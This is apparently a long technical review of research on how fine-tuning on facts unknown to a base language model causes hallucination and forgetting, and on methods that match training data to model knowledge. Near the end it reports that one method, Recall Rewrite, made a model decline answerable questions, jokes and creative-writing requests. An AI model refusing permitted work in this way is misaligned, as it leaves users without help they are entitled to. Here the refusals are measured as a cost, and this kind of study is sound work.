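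Evidence from more recent models is similarly mixed. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five models that had been fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. All five had lower average accuracy on two sets of factual questions than the models they were built from. The drop was 9.6 points for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and between 0.4 and 2.8 points for the other four. But the training data was mainly meant to teach reasoning, not facts, so the losses may have little to do with a mismatch in knowledge. Yao and colleagues point instead to models getting stuck repeating the same flawed line of thought.

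### Errors borrowed from instruction data

Developers usually fine-tune models on material more varied than trivia, including explanations, advice and essays. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) studied what causes models' errors after such training. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with LoRA, a lighter method.

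One fully fine-tuned Llama 2 model was asked for the longest and shortest words in English and answered "Hooptown U.S.A." and "atom". The first came from a training answer about Spokane, Washington, which hosts a very large basketball tournament, and the second came from an answer about something small. A LoRA version correctly answered with the 45-letter name of a lung disease and "a".

Four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the models' responses and looked for training examples that could have caused them. They traced about 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully fine-tuned models to the training data, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. These matches are judgments, and the experts were fairly generous, since a text search found only about 72% of the marked phrases anywhere in the training data. But most of the matches are unlikely to be due to chance, because the experts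 traced so few of the LoRA phrases.

Ghosh and colleagues show that full fine-tuning can lead a model to reuse training material in the wrong place. They did not check which training examples were new to the base model, so their results do not show that a model is more likely to misuse unknown facts in this way than known ones.

They also found that the length of the example answers matters. A model trained on 1,000 long, expert answers sometimes began correctly and then invented details to fill out its response, such as papers by Einstein on the quantum theory of the zinc and silver atoms. A new model trained on answers that GPT-4 had shortened invented less. Human judges found that only the original model had added false padding in 32.5% of comparisons, and that only the original model had made an error about the main facts in another 18%. However, none of the judges' five categories covered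 cases where only the new model was wrong. GPT-4's separate ratings also favoured the new model on factuality.

### Do the results hold for other models and shorter training?

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, partly because grading the full dataset took more than 15 million answers. Others have since found similar effects in other models. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on questions about other highly known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts.

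Fifty epochs is far more than developers normally use, and the harm in the main experiment appeared mostly after the point where early stopping would have ended training. But Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found large losses after only three epochs. They invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, then taught some of these biographies to a small Qwen model by further pretraining. During fine-tuning, all the facts of one type, such as universities, were new to the model, and the facts of the other three types were familiar. Accuracy on questions of the unfamiliar type fell by more than half, even for people whose biographies the model had learned. It also fell on the other types and on real Wikidata questions.

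The harm depended on how the unknown facts were distributed across types of question. Replacing a small share of the facts for one type with unknown ones did little damage if the rest stayed in the training data. The damage was much greater if the researchers removed the rest, though this also took away the model's practice at that type of question. A mostly familiar dataset could therefore still cause trouble if one topic in it is entirely new. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated these tests with real facts.

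In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five Llama models for a single epoch. Llama 3 8B scored 45.5% after training on 1,920 examples that the base model never got right, 57.5% with examples it got right between a quarter and half of the time, and 53.9% with examples it nearly always got right. So moderately known facts again gave the best result. Although the training lasted only one epoch, Ye and colleagues updated the weights after every eight examples, or 240 times in all, about as often as Gekhman and colleagues did in five epochs.

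Ye and colleagues replaced known examples with unknown ones but did not test simply removing the unknown ones, so their comparison doesn't show whether unknown examples are harmful or merely unhelpful. Training on 1,920 unknown examples instead of 240 did lower accuracy by 8.9 points, but accuracy also tended to fall beyond 240 examples for the other grades, though less steeply.

LoRA does not remove the risk if the model is trained hard enough to learn the new facts. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used it to teach Llama 3.1 8B up to 3,000 unknown facts over ten epochs. The model learned 98% of the largest set. As the number of new facts grew, its score fell on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. It also rarely declined to answer. LoRA may have protected Ghosh and colleagues'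 models mainly because they learned little from their training data.

A more serious limit is that the answers are short. A Wikidata question tests one fact, while a typical training answer combines wording and structure with many facts, some of which may be familiar to the model and others new. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Its accuracy on separate factual questions ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started, and they had no version trained without the unknown facts for comparison. Becker and colleagues have since tested factual claims in longer answers.

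Gekhman and colleagues also measured hallucination by counting wrong answers. This is reasonable for facts the base model knew, since a model that once answered correctly and now gives a different answer has started saying something false. The measure is much less informative for facts the model never knew. Except in the "I don't know" test, the models had no examples of declining to answer, and they got nearly all the unknown questions wrong at every stage. Fine-tuning could hardly have increased those errors, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning made the model more willing to guess instead of admitting that it didn't know.

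## Does such training teach guessing or damage old knowledge?

If a model answers a question correctly before fine-tuning but incorrectly afterward, it may have learned to guess, or it may have lost access to the fact. Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations, which imply different outcomes for facts the model already knew.

| Explanation | What training does | Prediction for old facts |
|---|---|---|
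| Habit | The model learns to answer whether or not it knows | Unknown facts do similar harm whatever their subjects are called |
| Storage | New facts take up room that old ones need | The harm grows with the number of new facts and affects old facts of all kinds |
| Interference | A new fact changes the model's answers about similar subjects | The harm falls mainly on old facts whose subjects resemble the new ones |

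The storage explanation builds on earlier research, cited in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), which found that the number of facts a model can store is proportional to its number of weights.

### Invented places and random identifiers

To separate the three, Kaplan and colleagues taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters which countries invented places were in. They assigned each place a real country at random. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions had the same wording for both kinds of name.

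The model learned all the new facts in both versions. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size from a thousand facts to a million.

The habit and storage explanations both predict similar losses here, because the two versions contained the same number of unknown facts. The test doesn't show what happens when a model runs out of storage capacity, though. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million answers add up to less than 8 million bits. But if pretraining had already filled the model, the random identifiers should have displaced old facts too.

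A graded version of the test used 10,000 facts and replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues measured how closely the model's hidden states for each type of name matched those for real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

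| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The type of answer mattered much less than how the places were named. Training on a million facts lowered scores by 38 to 41 points when the places had name-like identifiers and by about 4 points when the identifiers were random, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

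### How Bergadena could change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a single grid of numbers *W* that links subjects to answers. Each subject *x* has a key *k<sub>x</sub>*, the list of numbers that represents its name, and each answer *y* has a direction *u<sub>y</sub>*. The score of an answer is

$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

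and the model gives the answer with the highest score. A training step on new fact *j*, with subject *x<sub>j</sub>* and answer *a<sub>j</sub>*, also changes the scores for an old subject *x<sub>h</sub>*:

$$\Delta s_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\; k_{x_h}\rangle$$

Here *η* is the learning rate and *ū<sub>j</sub>* is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the model's current predictions. The first bracket is the strength of the push towards answer *y*. The second is the overlap between the two subjects' keys, which determines how much of that push reaches the old subject.

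Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 5, and that Italy leads Greece by 3 for Milan. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, Greece gains 3.5 points for Milan and overtakes Italy. If the new place has a random identifier with an overlap of 0.1, Greece gains only 0.5 and the answer stays right. (All these numbers are invented.)

With many new facts, the pushes go in different directions and partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the model is more likely to forget an old fact when this quantity is large:

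$$R_h = \frac{\eta}{m_h}\,\sqrt{\frac{S_h}{d}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_j \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle^2$$

Here *m<sub>h</sub>* is the right answer's lead over its nearest rival, and *d* is how many numbers a key contains. A fact with a small lead should therefore be easier to lose. This fits their main experiment on real facts, where accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts the model had always got right and by about 21 points on those it had got right only with some prompts.

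The formula can rank harms incorrectly when the number of facts and their similarity both change. Using the similarities in the table, each random identifier adds at least 0.2 to *S<sub>h</sub>* on average (0.45 squared), so a million of them add at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places can add no more than 10,000. The formula therefore predicts more harm from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places.

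Kaplan and colleagues present the formula only as a guide to which conditions do more harm, but in this comparison it gets the order wrong. Part of the similarity probably doesn't depend on the particular name, because hidden states have a lot in common whatever the question is about. Training updates that act through this common part push towards many different countries, so they may largely cancel. A better measure of overlap would remove the common part first.

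### Two ways to protect old facts

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds much of the model's factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues repeated their main experiment on real facts while updating only some of the weights.

| Weights updated | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on known facts in the training data | Accuracy on other known facts |
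|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | not applicable | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights protects old facts because the model learns hardly any new ones. This suits developers who want to change a model's format or style without adding knowledge. The method was less effective in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, where Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one weight matrix in each attention block.

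Their other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts. They first train the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the question format, and keep a frozen copy as a "teacher". Training then continues on all the facts, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{\text{teacher}}_j \,\|\, p^{\text{student}}_j\right)$$

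*L*<sub>task</sub> is the usual cross-entropy loss, *N* is the number of tokens, *λ* weights the penalty and *τ* is a temperature applied to both sets of predictions. The KL divergence is zero when the predictions match and grows as they differ more. If the teacher assigns 90% to Italy and 10% to Greece, and the student assigns 50% to each, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

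With self-distillation, setting *λ* to 1 and *τ* to 0.5, accuracy on old facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points in ordinary training. The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts. LoRA and penalties on weight changes worked much less well. The best of these alternatives left accuracy on old facts at 83.4%, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation.

In the test with 10,000 name-like places, applying the penalty to only the 76 tokens the teacher considered most likely worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. The protection of old facts therefore seems to come from preserving the teacher's ranking of plausible answers. But this doesn't settle the cause, because a habit of guessing would also change those rankings, and the penalty would suppress that habit too.

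Kaplan and colleagues also tested both remedies on the Alpaca instruction data. They used another model to rate the quality of the responses against reference answers.

| Training | Responses preferred to the reference | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

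The factual test had 229 questions, so self-distillation's lead over standard fine-tuning is about 13 questions. The preference rates came from 200 instructions and varied by a point or two across repeated tests of the same model. Self-distillation therefore seems to preserve response quality, while training only the attention weights may reduce it slightly.

Removing the unknown facts from the data can also reduce accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model only on the facts it knew best, its accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 16% to 5%. It was about 14% when the training data included unknown facts.

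### Does this rule out a habit of guessing?

Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions the model used to get right. Their test would therefore show no harm if a model kept every old fact but started making up which country a place is in whenever it had no information about that place.

The random identifiers also look unlike real names, so a model that learns to guess when it sees "Loc_" followed by a code may not carry that habit over to places with ordinary names. The graded test has the same problem, since a habit learned on more realistic names should carry over more easily to real places. The results rule out a guessing habit that affects all questions equally, but not one that spreads to similar questions.

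A habit of answering would not by itself make the model start giving the wrong location for Milan. For that to happen, its answers would have to depend less on the name in the question.

### Answering the question without using the name

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, propose that fine-tuning on weakly stored facts strengthens a shortcut. A model can answer a question about someone's occupation by recalling a fact about that person or by giving a common occupation, such as "actor". If it has stored the fact only weakly, the person's name does little to help it predict the right answer, so it learns to rely more on common occupations.

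They prove that this can happen in a transformer with one layer. Each example increases attention to either the name or the wording of the question, depending on which is the better guide to the answer. All questions of one type share the same wording, so a shift of attention towards the wording affects every name. The model gets a fact wrong when

$$\text{attention to the name} \leq \frac{c}{S}$$

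where *S* is how strongly the model has stored the fact and *c* is a constant. If *c* is 1, a fact with a strength of 2 fails once attention to the name drops to 50%, while a fact with a strength of 10 survives until it drops to 10%. The facts are still in the weights, but the model no longer uses them.

This can happen even when the training facts aren't new. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulation, every fact had appeared in pretraining, yet fine-tuning on the most common facts gave accuracy about 10 points higher than fine-tuning on the rarest.

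They then fine-tuned Llama 7B on two sets of questions with the same three answers, "USA", "soccer" and "actor". One set was about well-known subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. The test questions had other answers, so a model that repeated a training answer was always wrong. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones, and the second model attended less to names. Both did better than the base model, which scored 20.1% with no examples in its prompt, so training on obscure facts also helped overall, but less than training on well-known ones.

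Dang and colleagues also found that attention to people's names fell as the share of unknown facts in the training data rose. When they penalised changes in the output of the attention layers, the model lost less accuracy on the unfamiliar type of fact and on real Wikidata questions. This suggests that the change in attention causes some of the harm, although the penalty may also have limited other changes.

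To see how the damage spreads, researchers trained models on reasoning tasks that used unknown facts, such as working out whether a person's birth year is odd. They then tested the models on known facts, using questions that differed from the training task in wording, meaning or both.

| Test question compared with the training task | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identical task | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
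| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

The people's names were of the same kind throughout, so similarity between names can't explain these differences. Similar wording spread the damage far more than similar meaning did. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' shortcut, but it also fits a broader version of interference in which whole questions overlap, not just names.

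Other evidence suggests that the change in attention is not the main cause. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small transformers on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people. The models' recall of old facts collapsed early in fine-tuning, but their attention patterns stayed stable. Repeating some of the old biographies during fine-tuning only partly prevented the loss. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only the feed-forward weights caused the same loss as training all the weights, so retraining the attention weights was not necessary. The model's attention patterns could still have changed, because each attention layer works on the output of earlier layers.

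Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who did not appear in their training data. The models began giving confident wrong answers about these people at the same time as they began to learn facts in pretraining. A model can therefore start guessing before any fine-tuning, as it learns what kind of answer each question takes.

### Are the old facts lost or only hidden?

If old facts are still in the weights, further training should be able to recover them without teaching them again. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then finished with known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy on other known facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same data together worked less well. The known examples at the end helped even with types of fact they did not cover, so the model was not simply relearning the answers.

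Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found two kinds of forgetting. They pretrained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people. The answers about each group came from separate lists, for example two lists of cities. They then fine-tuned the model on new people, using only answers from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw that group again, and then slowly declined.

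The collapse happens because early training moves the hidden states for all subjects in the same direction, towards answers on the second list. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this common shift interferes, and further training reverses it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared. The slow decline remained, and it came from changes to individual facts. In a simpler version of the model, these changes moved each old subject towards the answers of the new subjects most like it.

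Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. Its recall of old facts partly recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products whose makers the model didn't know. They suggest that the type of product gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift stays useful. In both cases, removing the largest single direction of change from each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did not. Removing the largest direction also made the model worse at recalling the new facts.

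The common shift resembles a habit, since it pushes the model towards the kind of answer in the new data whatever the subject, while the slow decline resembles interference. Kaplan and colleagues' test with invented places may have mainly measured the decline. Their new answers were spread evenly across countries and the old answers came from the same countries, so a common shift would have had little effect.

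The way developers present new facts also affects how well a model remembers earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another. At the end, the model answered 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly when each fact had been taught as a sentence repeated in two formats, and 46% when each had been taught through 24 varied examples. A further experiment showed that the difference came from how the later facts were taught, not how the earlier fact had been taught. The later facts were the same in both versions, so the similarity of their subjects can't explain the difference.

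The model also partly retained many of the forgotten facts. In 54 cases, it failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition. In the median of these cases, a sentence stating the fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Testing for a habit of guessing requires a model that can decline to answer. Researchers could start with a chat model that declines questions about unfamiliar places and answers those about familiar ones. They would fine-tune one copy on invented places with name-like labels, another on random identifiers and a third on the same number of known facts. None of the training data would contain refusals. The third copy is needed because training on any data without refusals might make the model decline less often.

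They would then test each copy on real places it knew, real places it didn't know, and new invented places of both kinds. If training on unknown facts teaches guessing, the first two copies should decline fewer questions about unfamiliar places than the third, at least for names like those in their training data. If the only problem is interference, the first two copies should still decline these questions about as often as the third, but make more mistakes about real places with similar names.

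The wrong answers would also help identify the cause. Suppose every invented place whose name begins with "Berg" is in Greece, and the other invented places are spread evenly across all countries. Interference would make the model place Bergamo in Greece. If the model had instead learned to guess without using the name, its wrong answers for Bergamo would be spread across countries in the same way as for any other city.

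Finally, researchers could remove the largest direction of change from each weight matrix, as Palit and colleagues did. If this restored both the old facts and the refusals, forgetting and guessing would probably have a common cause. If it restored the facts but the model still guessed about unfamiliar places, developers would need a separate remedy for guessing.

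## Can fine-tuning data be matched to what the model knows?

Freezing weights or using self-distillation limits the damage that unknown facts do during training. Developers can also change the training examples to teach the same style and skills without including facts the base model lacks.

Nobody can list everything a model knows, so every method of matching fine-tuning data to the model's knowledge relies on an estimate of that knowledge. Some methods remove unknown facts, some keep them but add an expression of doubt, and some train on them less strongly.

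### Letting the model write its own examples

The simplest way to estimate what a model knows is to assume it knows whatever it writes. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on biographies of 500 people. They trained one copy on biographies the base model had written unaided and another on biographies it had written with retrieved documents. Retrieval raised the base model's supported-claim rate on test biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. But the copy trained on biographies written with retrieval scored 35.7%, slightly below the other copy's 37.9%.

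The effect was much larger in preference training. When the model was trained to prefer retrieved biographies to its own, its rate fell to 23.5%, compared with 41.6% when a fact-checker chose the better and worse of the model's own biographies.

The full method, FLAME, first sorts prompts by whether they need facts. A request for a story about a pig on the moon keeps its human-written answer, while a request for a history of coffee gets answers sampled from the base model. With Llama 2 70B, FLAME cut errors per biography from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct facts fell from 21.1 to 19.9. An automatic judge rated the FLAME model's general responses about as good as the ordinary model's.

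However, FLAME trains on the model's own answers, including any that are wrong. When Becker and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, it did slightly worse than ordinary SFT.

### Removing unfamiliar claims

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, remove uncertain claims from human-written answers. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims, and the base model's token probabilities give each claim an uncertainty score. GPT-4o then writes a new answer without the most uncertain quarter of the claims. The cut-off is a percentile, so a quarter of the claims count as unfamiliar however much the model knows.

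Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers full of specialised detail. As they increased the share of this dataset used for training from 10% to 100%, the percentage of supported claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. With the filtered answers, more data made the model more accurate, so the amount of training can't explain the fall.

Filtering also lowered the model's helpfulness ratings. But the judge was told to ignore whether the answers were true, so a model could lose points for leaving out an invented detail.

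Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, remove whole examples instead. Their method, NOVA, has the base model answer each prompt several times. An example scores as familiar if these answers resemble one another and many of them mean the same as the training answer. NOVA averages each example's rank for familiarity with its rank for general quality, and keeps the top 5% to 15%. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B trained on the Alpaca instructions with answers by GPT-4. MT-Bench tests how well a model handles conversations.

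| Training examples | Supported-claim rate in biographies | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Top 5% for quality | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Top 5% for familiarity | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| Top 5% for both (NOVA) | 50.5% | 64.6 |

Choosing examples only for familiarity gave the most accurate biographies but made the model much worse at conversation. Some of NOVA's gain may come from using less data. Three other selection methods that ignore familiarity reached about 47% with 5% of the examples, a gain more than half the size of NOVA's.

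A model's knowledge can change as it trains, so Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeat the selection in *Gradual Learning*. They fine-tune the model on facts it recalls only with some prompts, test it again, and add facts that have moved into this group. They also mix in some well-known facts to limit forgetting. The second stage raised Qwen2 7B's accuracy only from 33.0% to 33.8%, and further rounds brought no more improvement.

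After the first stage, about 10,400 facts the model had rarely or never recalled had moved up a grade, although none were in the training data. But about 5,300 moved up when the researchers retested the untrained model, so about half the change may be noise. They also didn't measure whether the model became less likely to invent answers.

### Keeping the facts but marking doubt

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) teaches the model to say when it is unsure instead of removing unknown facts. The base model answers each training question once. If it is right, the training answer ends with "I am sure", and if it is wrong, with "I am unsure". The training data keeps the correct answer in both cases, so the model still trains on facts it doesn't know.

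The results of R-Tuning varied with model size. Average precision is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On one set of questions from subjects outside the training data, LLaMA 13B's average precision was 77.3% after R-Tuning and 64.1% after ordinary training. But LLaMA 7B's was 74.6% after R-Tuning and 78.1% after ordinary training.

One attempt is a crude test of knowledge. The method in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* samples five answers and gives each training example a weight of

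$$w = \frac{c+1}{6}$$

where *c* is the number of correct answers. An example the model always gets right has six times the influence of one it never gets right. If all five answers are wrong, the training answer also gets a special "I don't know" token at the end.

The table compares this method with R-Tuning, adapted to use the same token, on Llama 3.2 3B. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy and precision figures.

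| Questions | Right answers marked as doubtful, R-Tuning | Right answers marked as doubtful, weighted training | Wrong answers marked as doubtful, R-Tuning | Wrong answers marked as doubtful, weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (HaluEval) | 50% | 11% | 90% | 56% |
| Medical (MedQA) | 75% | 22% | 90% | 51% |
| Science (SciQ) | 44% | 4% | 74% | 22% |

Weighted training caused far fewer needless doubts than R-Tuning but left many more wrong answers unmarked. Much of the difference probably comes from the rule for adding the token, since R-Tuning adds it after one wrong answer and weighted training only after five. Overall accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points lower with weighted training than with ordinary SFT.

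Marking individual claims in a long answer is harder. In a second method, called UNIT, Wu and colleagues left the training answers intact and added a list of the claims the model was uncertain about. The lists that the resulting models produced hardly distinguished true claims from false ones, with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 55%, where chance is 50%. The best possible cut-off for the uncertainty score would have raised this to only about 62%.

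Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, change the loss rather than the text. Their training data includes ratings of how well supported each sentence is, and a sentence that depends on a doubtful one inherits its risk. Where a risky sentence states a fact, PRISM adds a penalty proportional to

$$-\log(1-p)$$

where *p* is the model's probability for the next token in the training answer. The penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 2.3 at 90%, so it discourages high confidence. It applies only if the token is already the model's first choice and would remain so after the adjustment.

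PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests by 0.5 to 2.8 points across three models. But these tests gave the models documents to work from, so they are weak evidence of whether a model invents facts from memory. PRISM's risk ratings also describe the training text rather than what the base model knows, so a well-supported fact could be new to the model and still carry no penalty. In the same comparison, NOVA scored higher than ordinary SFT on two Qwen models but 4.3 points lower on Llama 3.1 8B.

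### Testing one claim at a time

In August 2026, Becker and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same data, 3,468 prompts and answers from the public Open Assistant collection. They also introduced Recall Rewrite, which estimates knowledge by asking the base model about each claim. For an answer explaining dark matter, it works as follows:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims and marks those that require knowledge. One is that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe.
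2. It writes five questions about this claim, such as what percentage of matter is dark matter.
3. The base model, Qwen3-4B, answers each question twice. All ten answers give 27%.
4. GPT-5 mini compares the answers with the claim. A claim counts as known if at least two questions draw a supporting answer and at most two draw a contradicting one. Here, every answer contradicts the claim.
5. GPT-5 mini rewrites the training answer without the claim, leaving a definition of dark matter. If too little remains to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal.

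The deleted claim was true. The base model had given dark matter's share of all mass and energy, not its share of matter.

Recall Rewrite removed 21% of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. Becker and colleagues also tested Evidence Rewrite, which starts with the base model's answers, as FLAME does, but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. They then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people. In the table below, the counts of unsupported claims are estimated from the other columns.

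| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Wu and colleagues' filter | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest rate, but Wu and colleagues' filter may offer the better trade-off. The filter removed about 2,900 unsupported claims and lost only 18 supported ones, while Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 and lost 2,500. On WildHalu, a test whose 500 subjects are more varied, Recall Rewrite lost more supported claims (about 1,900) than it removed unsupported ones (about 1,300). The filter removed about 600 unsupported claims there without reducing the number of supported ones.

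Much of the rise from 36.0% to 56.2% comes from the model declining to write about obscure people. For the 248 people whose biographies both models wrote, the supported-claim rate was about 49% after ordinary training and 56% after Recall Rewrite.

Most of these refusals were sensible. The ordinary model answered 248 of the 252 prompts that the Recall Rewrite model declined, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. The Recall Rewrite model refused needlessly more often on WildHalu. It declined to answer a question about the drug Lovenox, for which the ordinary model made 21 claims, all supported.

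Becker and colleagues also report a score that counts each refusal as a fully supported answer. On biographies, it rises from 34.1% to 76.4% with Recall Rewrite, mostly because of the refusals.

Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies seems to depend on teaching the model to refuse, and not only on removing unknown claims. When the researchers kept only 100 of the 302 refusals in the training data, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and its supported-claim rate fell to 43.9%. That is slightly below the rate for Wu and colleagues' filter, which kept far more supported claims.

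### Does harm grow with the share of unknown claims?

Becker and colleagues built three versions of the training data to test the effect of unknown claims more directly. Each had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The versions were meant to differ only in the mix of known and unknown claims in the ordinary answers, but the number of claims per answer also changed.

| Known share of claims that require knowledge | All claims per training answer | Biographies declined | Supported claims in biographies | Supported-claim rate, biographies | Supported-claim rate, WildHalu |
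|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

Replacing half of the known claims with unknown ones clearly did harm, but the last two rows barely differ. If every increase in the share of unknown claims did more damage, the 0% version should have been clearly worse than the 50% version.

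The design may explain part of this. Known claims were more common than unknown ones, and the researchers kept as many claims as each mix allowed. For an answer with more known claims than unknown ones, the 50% version kept every unknown claim and an equal number of known ones, while the 0% version kept only the unknown claims. The share of unknown claims doubled, but their number may have changed little. The result is evidence against harm that rises steadily with the share of unknown claims, but harm could still depend on their number.

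There could also be a threshold, with a few unknown claims causing most of the harm. It would show up between 50% and 100%, but Becker and colleagues tested no mix between those values.

The refusals suggest how a threshold might arise. All three versions contained the same 302 refusals, but only the version whose other answers all stayed within the model's knowledge taught it to decline biographies often. Kang and colleagues found that "I don't know" answers teach a model when to abstain only if they are paired with unfamiliar questions. In the 50% and 0% versions, ordinary answers also contained unfamiliar facts, so the model could no longer use its lack of knowledge to tell which prompts to decline.

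### Needless refusals and the cost of probing

Recall Rewrite also made the model decline more questions it should have answered. One test mixed real questions with unanswerable versions in which an invented concept replaced a noun. The model declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51% after ordinary training, but the share of answerable questions it declined also rose, from about 24% to 47%.

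Some of these refusals come from mistakes in the training data. In one prompt, the user said that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten any pizza. GPT-5 mini replaced the original answer, a correct "no", with a refusal, although the method had removed none of the answer's claims. The data also contained refusals to requests for jokes and drawings. On an instruction-following test, the resulting model declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly creative writing, and these refusals account for its entire drop in score on that test. Its average over four general tests was 68.9, compared with 69.8 after ordinary training.

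The estimates of what the model knows also contain errors. About 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting answers. The method removed them only because too few answers matched them.

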